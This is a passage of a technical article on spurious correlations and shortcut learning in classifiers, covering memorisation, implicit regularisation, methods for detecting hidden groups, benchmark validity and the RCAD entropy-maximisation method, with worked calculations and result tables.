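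For $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$ the sum dominates. Its minimum is about $0.46n$ with the core feature alone, $0.37n$ with the shortcut alone and $0.23n$ with both, at $v \approx 0.56$ and $u \approx 0.68$. The best classifier uses both features but gives the shortcut more weight. It misclassifies about 58% of new minority examples, close to the roughly 55% in the simulation. When the minority share reaches about 13%, the two weights become equal and the minority error falls to 50%. The shift towards the core feature is gradual, so the 15.9% from the simple count is best read as an approximate location for it.

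Sagawa and colleagues varied the simulation, and the results fit this account. When the groups were the same size, overparameterised models had lower worst-group error than every underparameterised one. Larger models did worse than small ones only when the shortcut coordinates were at least as informative as the core coordinates. When they replaced the shortcut with noise centred on zero, an overparameterised model again did best. The account also implies that removing majority examples should help where reweighting does not, and they found that it did.

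There is some evidence of the same split inside deep networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that strongly affects accuracy on the minority training examples but barely affects accuracy on the majority.

### When the core feature is accurate but harder to learn

In both of these models, the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. This isn't true of Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a network might still rely on the shortcut when the core feature is accurate, because the core feature is more complex. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies a related case in which the core feature predicts the label fully but has a smaller scale. A shortcut multiplied by 5 needs only a fifth of the weight, or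 a twenty-fifth of the squared norm, to have the same effect on the score, and gradient descent learns it sooner.

In two training runs, the shortcut matched the label in 90% of examples. In the first run, the inputs contained no noise unique to each example, so the model could not memorise individual examples. It learned the shortcut first, which fitted the majority. The loss was still high on the minority, where the shortcut did not match the label, and reducing it required the core feature. The model then learned that feature and classified new examples from both groups correctly. In the second run, each example had its own noise. The model again learned the shortcut first, but then used the noise to fit the minority examples. This brought the training loss to zero, so increasing the weight on the core feature could not reduce it further.

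Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear models, in the limit where the sample becomes very large and the weight penalty goes to zero. Without example-specific noise, accuracy on new examples tends to 1, but with noise in enough dimensions and a large enough scale for the shortcut, the prediction on a new example tends to equal the spurious attribute. Both results hold even when the shortcut matches the label in only slightly more than half of the training examples.

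If memorisation removes the pressure to learn the core feature, a training method might restore that pressure by making memorisation less useful. This is the idea behind their memorisation-aware training (MAT). It estimates what a network would predict for each training image if it had not trained on that image, and adds the logarithm of those probabilities to the outputs of the network in training:

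$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

The held-out probabilities $p^{\text{ho}}$ come from an earlier method that trains two networks on random halves of the data. Each network makes predictions for the half it was not trained on. A calibration step then corrects the probabilities using how often each predicted label occurred with each true label.

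Suppose the held-out prediction for a waterbird on land is 0.9 landbird and 0.1 waterbird. The shift is then $\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.9 \approx -2.2$, which favours the wrong answer, and the network must overcome it to reach a low loss. If the prediction for a waterbird on water is 0.9 waterbird and 0.1 landbird, the shift is about $+2.2$ and favours the right answer. The shift already includes what the background predicts, so learning the background reduces the loss by less, and the examples with wrong held-out predictions account for more of the loss.

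The table compares ERM with MAT. Neither method uses group labels for training, but both use them in the validation set to choose the final model. The task in MultiNLI is to classify how two sentences relate logically, and the shortcut is negation words. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of identity groups.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, MAT | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, MAT |
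|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Two competing methods reached slightly over 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When the validation set had no group labels either, MAT's advantage over ERM on CivilComments shrank to 0.9 points (68.1% against 67.2%).

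Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much training on each Waterbirds image raises the model's confidence in that image's label, a standard measure of memorisation. Minority images scored higher than majority images under ERM, while under MAT the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. The account predicts this pattern, but the result does not separate the effect of memorising less from the effect of learning the bird's features.

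Memorisation is not always harmful. In a regression example with noisy targets, the same authors found that a model whose inputs contained a little example-specific noise learned the true function and used the noise only to fit the errors in the targets. With ten times as much input noise, the model learned the function only partly.

### Overparameterisation as a hidden penalty

The explanations so far rely on a preference for small weights that isn't written into the loss. Bombari and Mondelli calculate the strength of this preference for regression trained by ordinary ERM. They measure reliance on spurious features by keeping the spurious part of an input, such as the blue background behind a boat, replacing the core part with one from an unrelated input, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

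For linear regression with no penalty and more examples than parameters, the expected score is exactly zero. The label depends linearly on the core part in their model, and least squares recovers the true weights apart from an error due to label noise, which is unrelated to the background. A ridge penalty changes this. Take one core and one spurious value, each with variance 1, with correlation $\alpha$ between them, and let the label equal the core value plus noise. In the large-sample limit, their formula gives the weights

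$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the effective strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and no penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. With $\tau = 0.1$ they are 0.725 and 0.225. Splitting the weight between two correlated features makes its squared length smaller, at the price of a slightly worse fit. A very large penalty eventually shrinks both weights towards zero.

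Their second theorem connects this to overparameterisation. They consider a random-features model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer, with $p$ trainable parameters, $2d$ input values and $n$ examples. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, its predictions are nearly the same as those of linear regression with a ridge penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda,$$

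where $\lambda$ is the penalty in the loss, and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde\mu^2$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the network's activation function. Even with $\lambda = 0$ the first term is positive, so the network behaves as if it had a penalty. For the tanh activation function with $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the hidden penalty is about 0.05, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation. With a more nearly linear activation function the penalty was about 0.005 and the correlation was close to zero.

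The first term does not depend on the number of parameters, so once a random-features model is well into the overparameterised range, making it larger should change its reliance on the shortcut very little. This is consistent with the flat worst-group errors that Sagawa and colleagues found under ERM, although their models were classifiers and this result is for regression.

The calculation also defines a "simple" feature as one whose covariance matrix has a large top eigenvalue. Backgrounds tend to fit this definition because large parts of them vary together, so most of their variance lies in a few directions. A ridge penalty shrinks weights less along such directions. Bombari and Mondelli tested this on photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, by spreading the background's variance more evenly across directions before training. The more evenly they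 spread the variance, the less the models relied on the background.

### Shortcuts without memorisation

A network can also use a shortcut when no training example is repeated, which means memorising old examples would not help. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, from June 2026, proves this for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

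The inputs are strings of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values. Neither value predicts the label on its own, so a network has to learn how they combine. The third value, $x_3$, is a shortcut that equals the label except in a small minority of examples. After about $\ln(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Without the shortcut, that many steps would have been enough to learn XOR.

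The proof follows the weights through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the sign that makes the neuron useful for predicting the label.
2. The weight on $x_3$ then grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so they fall far behind.
3. For most of training, the network already classifies the majority correctly by a wide margin. Those examples now produce very small gradients, and the weights for XOR almost stop growing.

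The theorem requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\ln d$. With a constant share, the minority examples keep producing gradients, and in simulations with $d = 100$ the network did learn XOR when the share was large enough. Some neurons came to represent XOR while others continued to represent the shortcut. In a simplified version with a single neuron, the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight after a training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) of about

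$$\frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/s_0)}{2q(1-q)\gamma},\qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-q}{q},$$

where $q$ is the minority share and $s_0$ the XOR weight when the shortcut weight settles. For $s_0 = 0.01$, this is about 13 at a minority share of 10% and about 59 at 1%.

This result is compatible with the experiments by Bayat and colleagues. In both, the network learns the shortcut first, and the minority examples can later force it to learn the core feature if there are enough of them and training lasts long enough. Memorisation prevents this correction by reducing the loss on the minority examples without the network learning the core feature.

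### Larger and pretrained models

Several later studies found that larger models do no worse on the worst group, and sometimes do better. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, training them all with ERM. Networks trained from scratch had about the same worst-group error at every size. Larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

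The results for networks trained from scratch agree with the original ERM experiments, in which worst-group error was already high and changed little with size. Only the reweighted models got worse with size. Later summaries sometimes miss this distinction. For example, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2020 networks as trained by ERM.

LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of model size depends on how the labels are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters and tried several ways of giving each label equal influence, none of which requires group labels. With a suitable method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points when they fitted every training label and by up to 40 when they did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger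 models did no better or did worse. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the rarer label more often or giving it more weight caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the small group of rare examples through repeated training on them.

Memorisation could also explain why pretraining helps. Suppose that a pretrained network represents the birds more clearly, and that this reduces the standard deviation of the average core value in the simulation above from 1 to 0.5. The core feature then has the wrong sign in only $\Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%$ of examples, or 68 out of 3,000. Relying on the core feature would therefore leave far fewer examples to memorise than the 300 left by the shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but Pham and colleagues did not test it, as they left the effect of pretraining to future work.

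Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images to text, without training them further on the test datasets. The models therefore could not have memorised a benchmark's minority group by training for the task, and any reliance on shortcuts came from the image-text pairs used in pretraining. The test datasets included CelebA and UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts at once, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow.

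| Rank correlation with | Overall accuracy, ImageNet | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, in 25 of the pairs, and the average gain was 2.6 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars, but the UrbanCars results varied widely and were almost evenly split between gains and losses.

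Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a curated set of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% in the worst group on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the averages cover different kinds of models, which may account for some of it. Chat-style models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best models of the time frequently relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but reduced their overall performance.

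## Finding out which spurious features a network relies on

More data from the same source helps against chance correlations but not against shortcuts, so it helps to find out which one a network relies on before choosing a remedy.

### Learning curves and group gaps

A simple test for reliance on chance correlations is to train the same network on a quarter, half and all of the data, and compare its training accuracy each time with its accuracy on new examples from the same source. If the network relies on such correlations, the gap between the two accuracies should shrink as the data grows. In the linear model above, which has 3,072 noise features, the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points with 2,000 examples to 5 points with 50,000.

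A shortcut barely affects the gap between training and validation accuracy because it works just as well on new examples from the same source. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender trained a network on 800 tissue images from Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset. They chose the images so that a colour cast, which depends on the hospital, matched the label 98% of the time. Validation accuracy was 99.0%, but accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from every group was 55.3%, and in the worst group it was 9.2%.

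We therefore need to compare accuracy group by group as the training set grows. If one group stays far behind, a shortcut is the likely cause. The gap can remain even with a large dataset. In *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ERM on CheXpert, which has over 200,000 chest X-rays, reached 89.8% accuracy on average but 31.2% in the worst group.

The comparison needs enough examples in the smallest group. The standard error of a group's accuracy $p$, measured on $m$ examples, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. At $p = 0.5$, this is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and 35 for two examples. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each minority group, so each group's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found choosing models this way unreliable.

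### Changing the suspected feature

A group gap does not prove that the network uses the attribute that defines the groups. Waterbirds on land might be harder to recognise because branches cover them. To measure the effect of the background, one can change it, leave the bird alone, and average the change in the probability of the right label:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_w(y_i\mid x_i) - p_w(y_i\mid x_i')\big],$$

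where $x_i'$ is the altered image. Replacing the background with noise or plain grey removes its information. Swapping in a background from the other class makes it point to the wrong label. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on water, 0.80 on grey and 0.30 in a forest. Removing the water costs only 0.15, but the swap costs 0.65 and changes the answer, so in this image the forest outweighs the bird.

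*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) applies both tests to photographs of people. After training on faces that all had black hair, a network was less confident about faces with grey hair, although hair colour could not have helped it tell the training classes apart. A network trained on images that paired hair colour with gender reversed its predictions when the test images reversed the pairing. The first result shows that noise tests can mislead, since confidence can fall merely because an image looks unfamiliar.

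A control helps here. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut with

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y\mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with group reweighting. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered $K$, but not in a version of the dataset where background and label were uncorrelated. Adding noise to the birds raised it.

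### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, applied the swap to a whole test set. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert images, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They selected training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. One test set had no correlation between sex and effusion, and another reversed the training correlation.

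They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with an effusion above a random image without one. Guessing gives 50%. The networks summarised each image in four numbers, normally two for effusion and two for sex. The "sex leakage" column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover sex from the numbers used for effusion, where 50% means no leakage.

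| Method | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, reversed test | Sex leakage | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79% | 46% | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 64% | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% | 52 |

Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations of sex and effusion more often. Adversarial training penalises features from which a second classifier can predict sex. The distance-correlation and mutual-information methods penalise statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers.

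ERM also scored 79% on the original test set, so neither that set nor the balanced one revealed the shortcut. The shortcut showed only on the reversed set, where the network ranked images slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The two best methods' one-point advantage is well within the variation between training runs, but they left much less information about sex in the effusion features.

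Even a moderate correlation could cause trouble. On CheXpert, several methods already beat ERM when 70–85% of the men in the training data had an effusion. On a handwriting dataset where the shortcut was stroke thickness, the methods brought no substantial gain over ERM up to 85%.

Müller and Berens knew which shortcut to test for. They describe an earlier COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Networks trained on it relied on several cues, including markers for the left and right side of the body, written annotations and image borders. Reversing the correlation with sex would not have exposed any of these. A network may also switch to another cue once it has been trained not to use the first.

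### When nobody has labelled the groups

A network's mistakes can help reveal a hidden minority group, but an overparameterised network may make none on its training data. Methods based on errors therefore limit the training of a first network or use examples held out from training. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a weak first network, treats the examples it gets wrong as stand-ins for the minority groups, and gives them more weight when training the final network. This assumes that most errors come from examples that break the shortcut. Mislabelled examples also produce errors, and giving them more weight harms the final network.

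Li and colleagues instead use clusters in their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF). They take each example's features from a network trained by ERM and average them within each class to get that class's centroid. If an example lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own class's, they put it in the suspected minority group.

Their model of the data shows when this works. Let an example with label $y = \pm1$ have features $[Ba,\ y,\ \delta]$, where $a$ is the spurious attribute, which equals $y$ with probability $\rho$, $B$ is its strength and $\delta$ is noise. The two centroids are $\pm[(2\rho-1)B,\ 1,\ 0]$. For an example with $y = 1$, the squared distance to its own centroid minus the squared distance to the other one is

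$$-4\big[(2\rho-1)B^2 a + 1\big].$$

This is always negative for the majority, where $a = 1$. For the minority, where $a = -1$, it is positive only if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. The shortcut's strength must therefore exceed about 1.05 at $\rho = 0.95$ and 2.24 at $\rho = 0.6$, compared with 1 for the core feature. Weaker shortcuts go undetected, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

NSF then takes the unweighted average of the two groups' centres within each class. It rescales the features to bring examples closer to this average and retrains the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each group. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. On Waterbirds, replacing the inferred groups with random ones cut worst-group accuracy from 91.1% to 74.0%, so the grouping accounts for most of the gain.

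Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for neurons rather than examples. For neuron $i$ and class $y$, they compute

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation on errors} - \text{median activation on correct predictions},$$

using held-out examples of that class. Suppose a neuron responds to forest. Among waterbirds its median activation might be 1.8 on the misclassified images and 0.3 on the others, a score of $+1.5$. A neuron that responds to webbed feet might score $-1.2$. NeuronTune sets every neuron with a positive score to zero and retrains the last layer with equal numbers from each class.

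The justification assumes that errors occur where the shortcut indicates the wrong label. In the linear model, the spurious part of the input is then about $-\gamma\mu$ for errors and $+\gamma\mu$ for correct predictions, where $\mu$ is the size of the label and $\gamma$ is the direction of the shortcut. The core part cancels, leaving a score of about $-2\mu\,\gamma^{T}w_i$ for a neuron with spurious weights $w_i$. In a real network, a neuron usually mixes core and spurious features, so removing it may also discard useful information.

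The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss, uses group labels for both training and validation. JTT uses them only to choose the final model, and NSF and NeuronTune do not use them at all.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
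| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The improvements on CivilComments should be read with some caution. Bayat and colleagues reported 69.5% for ERM on that dataset, 12 points higher than the ERM result here. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes reached 81.5% without removing any neurons, so removing them added less than a point. On CelebA, removing neurons raised the result from 53.9% to 83.1%.

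NeuronTune also depends on held-out data. When Zheng and colleagues identified neurons from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. They suggest that the network had memorised patterns in its training data. NSF also learns its rescaling from validation data. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set make minority examples much easier to find than in an ordinary held-out sample.

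Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) produces a heatmap for each image showing which parts affected the prediction, then clusters similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. If the heatmaps in a cluster highlight a watermark, for example, the watermark may be a spurious feature, and the images in that cluster are a candidate group. Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups from SpRAy for four of their nine dataset versions, including both versions with gender as the shortcut. Groups inferred by any method remain hypotheses until someone changes the suspected feature and measures the effect.

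### How far to trust the benchmarks

A method's rank can depend heavily on the dataset. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings. They propose that a valid benchmark should make ERM perform unevenly across groups, separate good methods from bad ones, and agree most with benchmarks that have a similar $K$.

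ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three tests. MultiNLI failed the last, so its column above deserves less weight. Waterbirds did well, but the comparison included Citybirds, a near copy with urban and rural backgrounds, which may have raised Waterbirds' agreement score.

Some disagreement is to be expected because the datasets pose different problems. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds but $-0.47$ for NICO++, where the shortcut does not seem to be the main difficulty. Bell and colleagues therefore advise computing $K$ for one's own dataset and using the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. This gave the best choice, or tied for it, on five of eight test datasets. Compared with choosing by the average over all benchmarks, it gained at most 2.2 points and lost 3.6 on one dataset. The procedure also requires group labels.

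In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most datasets that test a model in a new setting, such as another hospital, do not change the spurious correlation enough to test whether a method removes a model's reliance on it. On most of these datasets, models with higher accuracy in the original setting are also more accurate in the new one. This relationship should be weaker if relying on shortcuts seriously reduced accuracy in the new setting. *Spawrious* (2023) had already criticised test sets that do not reverse the training correlation.

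Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later gave a partial answer in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the test sets for examples that the otherwise better models tended to get wrong. Some of the subsets they found covered more than half of the test set, and on these subsets higher accuracy in the original setting went with lower accuracy in the new one. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they separated out examples that were simply hard to classify. Such a search could still pick up chance patterns, but this is less likely because the subsets were semantically coherent. The existing datasets may therefore be useful if researchers report results for these subsets.

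*SAGE* (September 2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) still test new methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. These datasets are reasonable tests for a strong, known shortcut, but they provide little evidence about chance correlations or shortcuts that nobody has identified.

### Choosing a remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
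|---|---|---|
| The train-test gap shrinks with more data from the same source, and no group stays far behind | Chance correlations | More data, or RCAD if data is scarce |
| One labelled group stays far behind, and swapping the feature changes predictions | A known shortcut | Rebalance the groups, or unlearn the feature |
| Errors or clusters suggest a group that nobody has labelled | Possibly an unknown shortcut | Inspect the examples, identify a feature and test it by swapping |
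| One group does badly, but swapping the feature has little effect | Probably not that feature | Check for wrong labels, harder images or another shortcut |

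## Maximising entropy on amplified samples

RCAD uses the network's own loss gradient to produce its amplified samples, so nobody has to name the spurious feature or label any groups.

### The procedure

For each training example, Setlur and colleagues first compute the usual loss, $-\log p_w(y\mid x)$, and its gradient with respect to the input. For a photograph, this gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. They then add a large multiple of the gradient to the image:

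$$\tilde x = x - \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p_w(y\mid x).$$

Training maximises the entropy of the prediction for $\tilde x$, together with the log-probability of the right label for the original image:

$$\hat w_{\text{RCAD}} = \arg\max_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\log p_w(y_i\mid x_i) + \lambda\, H_w(\tilde x_i)\Big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the new image lies from the original, and $\lambda$ controls how much the entropy counts. As code, the method takes five lines:

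```
def rcad_loss(x, y, alpha, lam):
    loss = -model(x).log_prob(y)
    x_far = x + alpha * loss.grad(x)
    entropy = model(x_far).entropy()
    return loss - lam * entropy
```

The new image has no label. Setlur and colleagues reason that because it no longer resembles the training data, there is no basis for preferring any label, and the network should spread its probability evenly. For regression, where the network predicts a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so maximising it favours a larger predicted variance.

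They used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.02$ for most of their image datasets, and $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ for the 2,000-image version of CIFAR-100. These values of $\lambda$ are small. With 100 labels the entropy cannot exceed $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so the entropy term can lower the training objective by at most 0.09 in the first setting and 0.46 in the second.

The step size is about ten times the one Setlur and colleagues used for adversarial training (around 0.05), which here means teaching a network to give slightly altered images their original label. (The method of the same name in the chest X-ray comparison used a second classifier instead.) The two step sizes are not quite on the same scale. Adversarial training uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by 0.05 and an image with 3,072 values moves a distance of $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.8$.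 RCAD multiplies the gradient itself, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it moves the image further than that only if the gradient is longer than about 5.5. The generated images they show do look very different from the originals.

RCAD took at most 30% more time per batch than ordinary training. ADA and ME-ADA, which take several gradient steps to alter each image, took 160% and 185% more. RCAD runs the network on twice as many images as ordinary training, so a count of operations would suggest an increase of more than 30%. Loading and preparing the data probably took up part of the time in these experiments, so the increase could be larger on a processor that is already fully occupied.

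### One update by hand

We can work through the linear model by hand with one core feature and one noise feature, whose weights are $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ in that order. The training example is $x = (0.5, 0.9)$ with label $y = +1$.

For this model, Setlur and colleagues replace the usual loss with the margin loss $\max(0,\ \gamma - y\,(w\cdot x))$, with $\gamma = 2$. They also replace the entropy with $e^{-|w\cdot x|}$, which likewise peaks at a score of zero and falls off in the same way for large scores. After every update they rescale the weights to length 1. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the update goes as follows:

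1. The score is $w\cdot x = 0.40 + 0.54 = 0.94$. This is below 2, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-y\,w = (-0.8, -0.6)$.
2. The new point is $\tilde x = (0.5, 0.9) + 0.7\,(-0.8, -0.6) = (-0.06, 0.48)$. The core feature has nearly gone, but about half of the noise remains.
3. The new score is $-0.048 + 0.288 = 0.24$. The noise feature alone is responsible for its sign.
4. With $\tilde x$ held fixed, the gradient of $e^{-|w\cdot\tilde x|}$ with respect to the weights is $-e^{-0.24}\,(-0.06, 0.48) \approx (+0.05, -0.38)$.
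5. Moving the weights along this gradient lowers the noise weight and slightly raises the core weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rescaled weights are $(0.820, 0.573)$.

The true entropy would have a gradient in the same direction but about a thirteenth as large, because the entropy is nearly flat around a score of zero.

If we repeat the update with $\alpha = 0.01$, the new point is $(0.492, 0.894)$, almost the same as the original, and the gradient is $(-0.19, -0.35)$, so both weights fall. The core feature is still present at this point, so the network's confidence was justified, but the entropy term penalises it anyway.

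In this example, the rescaling hides the harm. The noise value is so large that the noise weight falls proportionally faster than the core weight, so the core weight is slightly higher after rescaling. A second example with less noise, $x = (0.5, 0.1)$, shows the harm. The table also includes a very long step.

| Example | $\alpha$ | New point | Gradient for the weights | Weights after rescaling |
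|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.01 | (0.49, 0.89) | (−0.19, −0.35) | (0.810, 0.586) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.7 | (−0.06, 0.48) | (+0.05, −0.38) | (0.820, 0.573) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 3 | (−1.90, −0.90) | (−0.24, −0.11) | (0.797, 0.604) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.01 | (0.49, 0.09) | (−0.31, −0.06) | (0.791, 0.611) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.7 | (−0.06, −0.32) | (−0.05, −0.25) | (0.810, 0.586) |

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the noise weight falls in both examples. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it rises from 0.600 to 0.611 in the second.

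The reason is that the step subtracts $\alpha$ from every example's margin:

$$y\,(w\cdot\tilde x) = y\,(w\cdot x) - \alpha .$$

Maximising the entropy then pulls the original margins towards $\alpha$. The core feature gives almost every example the same margin, while the noise spreads the margins out. When $\alpha$ is close to the typical margin, reducing the noise weight brings the margins closer to it. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the entropy term favours smaller margins, and reducing the core weight is one way to get them.

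We can check this by averaging $e^{-|w\cdot\tilde x|}$ over new examples, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ as before. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the average is 0.82 for the ideal weights $(1, 0)$ and 0.63 for $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the entropy term strongly favours dropping the noise. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the averages are 0.62 and 0.61, so the term barely favours dropping it. At $\alpha = 3$ they are 0.083 and 0.088, so the term slightly favours keeping it.

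Setlur and colleagues saw the same contrast when they ran the model with eight noise features and 20 training examples. RCAD with a step size of $\alpha = 0.7$ removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on noise, but with $\alpha = 0.01$ the classifier depended on noise more than after ERM. On the 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, RCAD helped only with a step size above about 0.5.

### Whether to differentiate through the new image

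The calculation above holds $\tilde x$ fixed while the weights change. But $\tilde x$ depends on the weights, because they determine the gradient that produced it. The five lines of code could be read either way, but the formula for the objective, read literally, includes this dependence, and so does the proof that RCAD removes noise features.

Including the dependence makes almost no difference in the linear model. It replaces $x - \alpha y w$ in the gradient with $x - 2\alpha y w$. For the first example with $\alpha = 0.7$, the gradient changes from $(+0.05, -0.38)$ to $(+0.49, -0.05)$, but the rescaled weights are $(0.819, 0.574)$, practically the same as before. The two gradients differ by a multiple of $w$, which changes the length of the weight vector, and rescaling undoes that.

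Ordinary networks do not rescale their weights in this way, so differentiating through $\tilde x$ could matter for them. It requires second derivatives, which take longer to compute. It also lets training raise the entropy without unlearning the feature, by changing the network's input gradients so that $\tilde x$ lands where the output entropy is already high. Holding $\tilde x$ fixed avoids both problems.

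### What adversarial directions contain

Setlur and colleagues chose the adversarial direction because they assumed it consists of noisy features that match the label on a few samples. They cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) for this, but that paper showed nearly the opposite, that small adversarial changes to an image contain features that predict the label on new images.

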